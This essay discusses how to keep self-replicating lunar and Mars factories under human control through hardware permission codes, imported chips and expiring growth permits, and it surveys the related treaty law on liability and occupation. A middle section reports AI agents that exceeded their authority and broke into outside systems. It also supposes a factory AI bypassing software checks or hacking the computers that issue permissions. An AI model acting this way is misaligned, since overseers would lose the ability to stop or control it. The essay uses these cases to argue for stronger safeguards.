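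The greatest weakness of this control is that engineers are trying to end the dependence on imported parts. Metzger and colleagues want the Moon to make all its own electronics by the sixth generation of machines. If they succeed, the owners will lose their most reliable way to stop the factories just as the factories become numerous and need little supervision. Safety is a good reason to keep importing the last few percent of parts, even after the factories become technically able to make them.

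### Permission for each copy

Requiring approval from Earth before every copy would add almost no delay. A factory on Mars that takes a year to build a copy can easily wait 45 minutes for an answer from Earth. Each request would also let people compare the factory's design, faults and output with what they approved.

The work of reviewing requests grows with the number of factories, however. If each review takes one person a week, about 20 people could handle 1,024 requests a year, but ten doublings later the work would require more than 20,000 people. Reviewers may also start to approve everything if they are under pressure to let the factories keep growing. To reduce the number of reviews, the owners could approve a quota for a whole family of factories and check the total with images from orbit.

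The permission must be something the machines physically need. Anyone who can edit the factory's software, possibly including the AI that runs the factory, could easily bypass a software check that waits for approval. A stronger arrangement would use imported processors that each need a different code from Earth to start. The owners would have to guard the codes, and could require several people to issue them together, so that no single thief or faction could approve copies.

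The Foresight Guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft for nanotechnology in 1999 and 2000, recommend that replicating systems keep records of what they have built and that designers program termination dates into them. They also recommend encrypting plans so that any copying error turns them into nonsense. An altered machine would then fail to reproduce instead of passing on the alteration. Encryption also makes the plans harder to steal, which Dyson thought was the most interesting idea in the guidelines.

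### AI agents that exceeded their authority

Recent experience with AI agents is a reason to put these checks in hardware. In 2026, AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. In several cases, agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the computers of outside organisations.

These incidents show that capable agents can cross a boundary while working on an assigned task, even when engineers believe they have closed off the test environment. An AI with a production target could likewise treat a permission check as an obstacle to get round. The incidents also show that monitoring has to be independent of the agent, because its developers may not notice at once that it has left its assigned area.

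These incidents are weak evidence that a factory's AI would try to multiply factories. The agents were doing hacking tasks, and breaking into another computer takes only software and a network connection, while building an unauthorised factory takes months of digging, smelting and assembly in plain view. The incidents also don't show how often an AI trained to run furnaces would exceed its authority. The most worrying case is probably an AI that breaks into the computers that issue permissions, then builds the copies with apparently valid approval. Withholding parts would still stop it, unless it could order those as well.

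### Keeping the factory in one place

Freitas and Merkle argue that replicators don't need to operate freely in the outside world and can instead stay in an artificial, controlled environment, making simpler products that can't replicate. Drexler later came to a similar view. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, he now considers tiny self-replicating machines needlessly inefficient and prefers to put small tools together in a larger factory.

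A self-replicating space factory conflicts with the Foresight Guidelines, which rule out artificial replicators that can replicate "in a natural, uncontrolled environment". A lunar factory is meant to do this, using the local soil. It would meet the rule only if it needed something from Earth to replicate, such as chips or broadcast instructions. In its favour, a factory on the Moon doesn't compete with living things for resources, which is part of what Freitas and Merkle mean by "inherently safe".

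The Moon would also contain a growing factory fairly well, because machines that can't build rockets can't leave on their own. But the electromagnetic launcher that SpaceX plans for its satellites might throw the parts of a new seed off the Moon. Its operators would need to inspect each load and should probably control the launcher separately from the factories.

Ellery and Eiben consider a stricter form of confinement, in which one central plant builds all the machines and none of the machines can build a plant. The plant would be easy to shut down, but they reject the design as impractical because it would end exponential growth. The design would suit a customer who wants only a steady supply of satellites.

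Limits on each factory don't necessarily limit the whole network. In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, each automatic factory stays within its own territory, but the network can keep expanding. The survivors of a war also have no way to tell the factories that the war is over. The factories follow their instructions perfectly, which is a problem because nobody can change those instructions.

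### When contact is lost

A factory that stops whenever it loses contact with Earth is safer than one that carries on, but it may spend much of its time idle. The regulations of the television contest *BattleBots*, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, impose a strict version of this shutdown rule on remote-controlled fighting robots, which must cut power to their motors and weapons within one second of losing their radio signal.

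A factory on Mars that followed the same rule without relay satellites would be out of contact for about half of each day, so it would take about twice as long to double. Frequent stops would also damage furnaces. If a crew were on site, a complete shutdown could kill them, because the factory's power also runs their air supply.

Continuing by default avoids all this, but it leaves people unable to stop the factory if the link fails permanently. A mistaken command could cut the link permanently, as one did with the Viking 1 lander, and a factory could pass the bad software on to its copies. A spacecraft sent to shut the factory down would reach the Moon in days, but launch opportunities for Mars come every 26 months and the journey takes about seven more. A factory that doubles in size every year and loses contact just after a launch opportunity would be nearly seven times as large when the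 spacecraft arrived.

A reasonable compromise is to let the factory grow only for a limited time. Each message from Earth allows it to keep growing for a fixed period, say 30 days, and growth stops when the period runs out. Thirty days is long enough to cover the two weeks when the Sun disrupts radio contact with Mars, and a factory that doubles yearly grows by only 6 percent in 30 days. The factory needs a clock that its software can't reset.

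Different jobs should stop at different times. A hauler that is being steered directly should stop within seconds of losing its signal. Furnaces, repairs and life support should continue for as long as they safely can. The factory shouldn't start a new copy without fresh permission, since delaying a copy does little harm.

An enemy can exploit either default by jamming the radio. Jamming halts a factory designed to stop when it loses contact, and blocks the stop command to one designed to keep growing. If permission to grow expires after 30 days unless renewed, a jammer can still halt growth but can't make it continue past that limit. Most owners would be better off losing production than being unable to stop the factory.

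### The dispute over interstellar probes

Once self-replicating probes had spread to other stars, no spacecraft could catch them in time, so their built-in limits would have to work without outside help. Scientists have argued since the early 1980s about whether any civilisation would risk those limits failing.

Tipler (1981), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, extended an argument by Michael Hart. He argued that since nobody has found such a probe in the solar system, humanity is alone. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), the reasoning is that if even one other civilisation had sent out probes, they should have reached every star by now.

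Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that any civilisation intelligent enough to build the probes would see the danger and choose not to. According to Centauri Dreams, they calculated that unchecked probes would by now have begun to consume a huge fraction of the Galaxy's raw materials, endangering their makers and everyone else. If they were right, the absence of probes would be evidence of caution rather than of an empty Galaxy.

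Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler did. Freitas and Merkle explain that distance also limits growth, because a population of probes can't expand faster than its members travel. The number of fast replicators therefore ends up growing only with the cube of time, which is still enough to fill a galaxy eventually but is far slower than unlimited doubling.

In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery objects that Sagan and Newman's argument requires every civilisation to decide against building the probes, while Tipler's requires only one exception. A reader of Centauri Dreams made a similar point, noting that people built nuclear weapons even though they threaten their makers too. These are good objections to the claim that nobody would build the probes, but they don't show that the probes are any safer. If anything, they suggest someone might build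 them despite the danger.

Robert Freitas took a third position in 1983, arguing that the missing evidence rules out only civilisations whose technology spreads without restraint, since restrained ones could be hard to observe. Restraint would require limits that work, such as Ellery's counter. Ellery estimated that the probes would take about a million years to spread across the Galaxy, and nobody could inspect the counters during that time. Science Frontiers reports that readers who wrote to *Physics Today* in 1982 worried that radiation might alter the probes' programs and change their objectives.

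People can watch and reach factories on the Moon, so this problem takes a different form there. The warning becomes more relevant as factories spread to the asteroid belt and beyond, where inspection takes years.

### Should the machines be allowed to evolve?

Machines that could evolve might adapt to places their designers knew little about. Ellery and Eiben discuss this possibility, although their safeguards for a lunar factory, such as error-correcting codes for the plans, are meant to produce copies that never change.

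A factory that replicates doesn't necessarily evolve. Von Neumann designed his self-replicating machine to survive some mutations because he wanted to understand how complexity can increase, Freitas and Merkle explain. A factory doesn't need that ability. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's view that building a replicator capable of evolution would be "a distinct and challenging goal." In ordinary machinery, a random change to the plans usually produces something that doesn't work.

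Evolution would be dangerous mainly because it favors faster copying, even when that conflicts with what the owners want. Suppose one factory in a thousand stops making goods so it can copy itself every 10 months instead of every 12. Its descendants make up only 1.6 percent of all factories after 20 years, but 80 percent after 60. A factory that ignored its generation limit would have an even greater advantage. Over the ten or twenty generations that a lunar project needs, inspection should be able to catch such a lineage while it is still rare.

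Eiben's proposed "EvoSphere" would keep evolution under human control. Computers freely combine the designs of successful robots, but only one central facility can build the results. New robots learn to use their bodies in a nursery, and only those that perform well go on to reproduce. People can stop the evolution by closing the facility, although the existing robots keep running. Relying on one facility protects against unwanted variants but prevents exponential growth.

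People could also choose a goal and let the machines evolve towards it. Ellery and a colleague used this method in software to design a rover's chassis, selecting the designs that could pull hardest on soft ground. Ellery and Eiben ask whether a similar test could steer a family of real factories, but doubt that it would give people full control. They think partial control is worse than none because it creates an "illusion of control".

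That is too strong as a general rule. The paper's own kill switches and error-correcting codes each give only partial control, which is why it recommends using them together. But it is a fair warning about evolution, since a selection test may reward machines that pass it without serving the purpose people chose it for. For a factory in the solar system, engineers can get most of the benefit of evolution by evolving designs in simulation on Earth, building and testing the best ones, and sending the final plans to machines that copy them without change.

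## Who is legally answerable for a factory that runs itself?

If a private company builds a factory on the Moon, its government is answerable for it, even if no person is running it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, countries are responsible for what their companies do in space as well as for what their own agencies do. Governments don't normally answer to one another for private factories on Earth. The rules on paying for damage have a large gap, however, because they depend on who launched the object that caused the damage, and nobody launches a machine that a factory builds on the Moon.

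The table gives the articles that matter most, from the text published by the United Nations (2002).

| Article | Rule | Effect on a lunar factory |
|---|---|---|
| II | No country may appropriate any part of space, by use, occupation or any other means | The owner's country can't claim the ground |
| VI | Countries are responsible for their national activities in space and must authorise and supervise private ones | The company needs its government's permission |
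| VII | A country is liable for damage by an object if it launched the object, arranged the launch or provided the launch site | Several countries may be liable for the seed |
| VIII | The country that registers a launched object keeps jurisdiction and control over it | That country's law applies to the seed |
| IX | Countries must have due regard for others' interests and consult before potentially harmful interference | The government may have to consult the factory's neighbours |

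Article VI makes a country responsible for ensuring that the activity obeys the treaty. Under Article VII, the country is also liable for damage, and may have to pay for it even if it broke no rule.

### Does supervision need a person who can step in?

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States wanted room for companies. They agreed that companies could operate under the "authorization and continuing supervision" of the appropriate country. The treaty doesn't define supervision or specify which country is appropriate when a company based in one country runs its machines from another.

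In practice, governments supervise companies by licensing and overseeing them under national law, as the Orange County Bar Association's *Space Law 101* (2025) explains. On this reading, a factory could lawfully run itself if its owner had a licence, reported regularly and let officials audit the operation. The wording of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty supports this, because it is about a government supervising a company, not an operator supervising a machine.

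Some lawyers worry that AI undermines this arrangement. Martin and Freeland list human control and judgement among the principles that AI in space challenges. Von der Dunk (2025), in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, writes that law gives rights and duties to people, and that it can apply to companies and governments because people run them. He argues that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes doubtful whether people are still making the decisions.

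Article VI arguably even requires that someone be able to intervene. A government has to ensure that its companies obey the treaty, and it can do little to ensure that if nobody can stop the factory.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty can't plausibly require someone to be able to step in at every moment. Spacecraft on Mars are out of reach for about two weeks whenever the Sun blocks their signals, and governments don't treat those missions as illegal. But paperwork alone isn't enough. If the number of factories doubles every year, an annual audit will find twice as many as the last one did, and an auditor who finds a violation needs some way to end it.

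The most sensible test of supervision is whether the government can discover a problem and have the growth stopped before the problem gets much worse. If a factory doubles yearly, the government has weeks to do this, so nobody has to sit at the controls. But the factory needs a reliable means of stopping, and a government that licensed it without one would struggle to show that it was supervising the factory at all.

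Other countries can also inspect a factory on the Moon themselves. Article XII opens all installations there to their representatives, provided they give reasonable notice and allow similar visits in return.

### A machine that nobody launched

Suppose an American company lands a seed on the Moon, and the United States registers it. The factory builds a hauler out of lunar iron, and the hauler drives into a Japanese rover. The United States is responsible for the factory's activities under Article VI. Whether it has to pay for the rover depends first on whether the hauler is a "space object".

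The 1972 Liability Convention, which expands on Article VII, states only that a space object includes its component parts, its launch vehicle and that vehicle's parts. *Interpreting "Damage Caused by Space Objects" under the 1972 Liability Convention* (2013) criticises this definition as unclear.

One reason to count the hauler as a space object is that it descends from machines people built. Muzyka (2023), in *Space Products and Space-Made Products*, argues that such an object still counts as human-made, even if other machines built it. That seems right, but it shows only that the hauler is artificial. Muzyka also defines a space object as something launched into space or landed on a celestial body, which excludes the hauler.

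Japan could argue instead that the hauler is a component of the seed. This would be convincing for a new arm bolted onto one of the original robots, but much less so for a separate factory two kilometres away. An imported chip might provide the missing legal link, especially if the chip made the decision that caused the crash. But Perry (2026) points out in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* that cargo normally loses its legal link to the spacecraft that carried it once it leaves, and that many items have no registration of their own. The argument also weakens as the factory makes more of its own parts.

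The closest precedent comes from the International Space Station. Mineiro and Lal (2014), in *Legal Uncertainties Related to Additive Manufacturing in Space*, note that the United States has registered objects released from the station, which suggests that releasing something from a facility in space can count as launching it. But none of those objects was made in space, and they knew of no country that had registered an object that was. The precedent would suit a satellite thrown off the Moon by an electromagnetic launcher, but it would be hard to apply to a hauler that rolls out of a workshop.

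Perry concludes that things made from materials found in space have no country of registry under the current treaties. Only a launching country has a duty to register an object, so nobody has to register an object that has no launching country. National laws can have the same gap. According to a United Nations (2025) paper, Algeria's 2019 law requires registration of objects for which Algeria is the launching country. Muzyka writes that a bill in the US Congress would have covered objects manufactured in space if they could operate "autonomously". The bill, which never passed, used the word to mean only that the objects could work without the machine that made them.

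The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group, a group of experts from governments, industry and universities, has proposed a way around the problem. Leiden University's *Working Group hosted by IIASL adopts space resources provisions* (2019) reports that the group adopted 20 "building blocks" for a future international framework. One would give countries jurisdiction over "space-made products" used in the resource activities for which they are responsible. This rule doesn't depend on a launch, so it would cover a tenth-generation hauler as well as the first. But the building blocks aren't binding, and Muzyka warns that other countries might object to treating such products as space objects.

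Ownership of the hauler is also unclear. Article VIII preserves ownership that already existed on Earth, as Leterre (2020) explains in *Back to the Future*, but it doesn't cover objects made from lunar soil. Leterre suggests borrowing the Roman rule of specification, under which a person who makes a new thing from someone else's material owns the result. If a machine made the object, the machine's owner would presumably own it, and one could trace ownership back through the generations to the seed.

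### Who pays for the damage?

Even if the hauler counts as a space object, Japan still has to prove fault. The launching country has to pay for damage on Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight even if no one was at fault. That rule could apply if a satellite made on the Moon fell on a house. For damage anywhere else, the launching country pays only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault.

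The Convention doesn't define fault. Perry thinks it can mean negligence, but warns that negligence may be very hard to prove in space, where investigators often can't recover the evidence. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, notes that a country could also argue that it breached no standard of care because the AI acted on its own.

If an operator on Earth drove the hauler into the rover while looking at another screen, the fault would be obvious. If the hauler's software misclassified the rover as a boulder, nobody would have done anything wrong at the moment of the crash. Japan would have to look for an earlier mistake, such as engineers failing to test the software near other people's equipment, or the company continuing to use a version it knew was unreliable. Those are human mistakes, so the defence that Li describes shouldn't always succeed, but most of the evidence would be on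 the company's computers. Owners may even benefit under the current rule from removing people from the factory, because that leaves fewer human decisions for a victim to challenge.

Li proposes writing standards of care specifically for AI systems. This could help Japan. Perry explains that breaking an established rule can itself count as evidence of negligence, so Japan might need to show only that the company had skipped a required test, not why the software failed. Some lawyers would go further and make the launching country prove it was not at fault, but Perry doubts governments would accept this.

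The Convention also leaves some victims without a claim even when fault is clear. It excludes the launching country's own nationals, so an American company whose rover was wrecked would have to rely on American law. The fault rule protects only space objects and the people and property on board them, so it doesn't cover an astronaut walking on the surface. And if the Japanese had built their rover on the Moon from lunar metal, it might not count as a space object.

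Japan would have to make its claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. If another year of negotiation didn't settle the claim, either country could demand a three-member commission, but its decision would be binding only if both had agreed to that.

Making launching countries liable for all of a seed's descendants would close the gap, but it would be harsh. If France provided the launch site for a foreign company's seed, France could be liable ten years later for 1,024 factories it had no control over. Li already sees a fairness problem when a country is liable for an AI's actions merely because it provided the launch facilities.

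One of Perry's proposals seems better suited to a growing factory. Every space object, including ones made in space, would have a single registered operator, who would be liable for any damage the object caused. The rules could include compulsory insurance and a cap on payments. An insurer would presumably want to know how many copies the policy covered, which would give the owner a financial reason to limit them.

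For the longer term, Perry favours letting the founders and participants of each space venture choose its legal system. That may work for a settlement, but an unstaffed factory has no residents to consult, so its owner would in effect choose the law for anyone who came near it.

### Could a factory take over a site by growing?

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets every country use the Moon, while Article II forbids appropriation "by means of use or occupation". Using the Moon for a factory requires occupying a site, so occupation alone can't be illegal. It is less clear whether a factory and its copies could cover so much ground that their occupation amounts to appropriation.

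On a narrow reading, Article II means only that using land never gives a country a right to own it. The factories could then spread indefinitely as long as no government claimed the land. On a broader reading, shutting everyone else out counts as appropriation even if no one claims the land.

The narrow reading works well enough for a small base, but badly for a factory that keeps copying itself. At the size NASA's team designed, 1,024 factories would cover about 11.6 square kilometres. That is a tiny part of the Moon, but the ridges near its south pole that are sunlit for most of the year are also small. Factories covering those ridges could keep others out of some of the best sites for solar power.

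Article II would be a poor fit for a runaway factory, because no government would have decided to take the land. Other countries would have a better argument under Article I, which guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies, or under Article IX, which deals with consultation. Consulting other countries about one factory doesn't count as consulting them about a thousand, so a government should either agree a final size with them at the start or consult them again before the factories spread to new ground.

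The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020 and many more have joined since, add the idea of a safety zone. A government announces an area in which its operations could cause harmful interference, and others coordinate with it before entering. The zone's size should depend on the operation, and the zone should end when the operation does.

The zone can therefore grow with the factory. With a margin of 500 metres, one factory the size of NASA's would need a zone of about one square kilometre. If 1,024 of them formed a single disk without gaps, the zone would be about 18 square kilometres. The Accords preserve free access, so the zone would not be the owner's property. Visitors might still stay away if they could coordinate only with machines that had never dealt with visitors. Agreeing on a maximum size before the seed lands would prevent the zone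 from expanding automatically with the factory.

The Accords aren't binding, and Perry notes that China and Russia haven't signed them. But safety zones and consultations have support beyond the Accords, since Hoffman lists both among the Hague group's recommendations.

### Rules in preparation

The space treaties, the Artemis Accords and the Hague building blocks contain no rules specifically for self-replicating machines or for factories that operate without people. The main effort at the United Nations is a working group on space resources, which is drafting non-binding recommended principles under a plan that runs to 2027. These principles concern the extraction and use of resources, so they are more likely to cover a factory's mining than its self-replication. The Hague group also preferred to add rules as the technology develops rather than regulate everything in advance.

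National laws have mostly moved towards encouraging private business. *The Development of National Space Legislation in Asia* describes such a shift since the 2010s, from an earlier focus on launch licences and international liability. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws letting companies own the resources they extract. These laws don't limit how many machines a company may build from those resources.

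The United States first authorised commercial space activity at the launch stage, a practice The Space Review traces to a Reagan administration directive and the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. The government still has no complete system for approving what a company does after it reaches the Moon. In August 2025 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise new kinds of missions individually.

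Individual authorisation would suit a self-replicating factory. A licence could name the liable operator, limit the number of copies and the area, and require fresh approval for any further growth. Governments could impose these conditions under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty without a new treaty.

The danger is that companies will go to whichever country sets the lightest conditions, as shipowners often do. One of Perry's proposals would let operators choose where to register an object built in space, so that they could work under the most accommodating laws. This would be good for business, but a factory rejected by one government could then get a licence from another.
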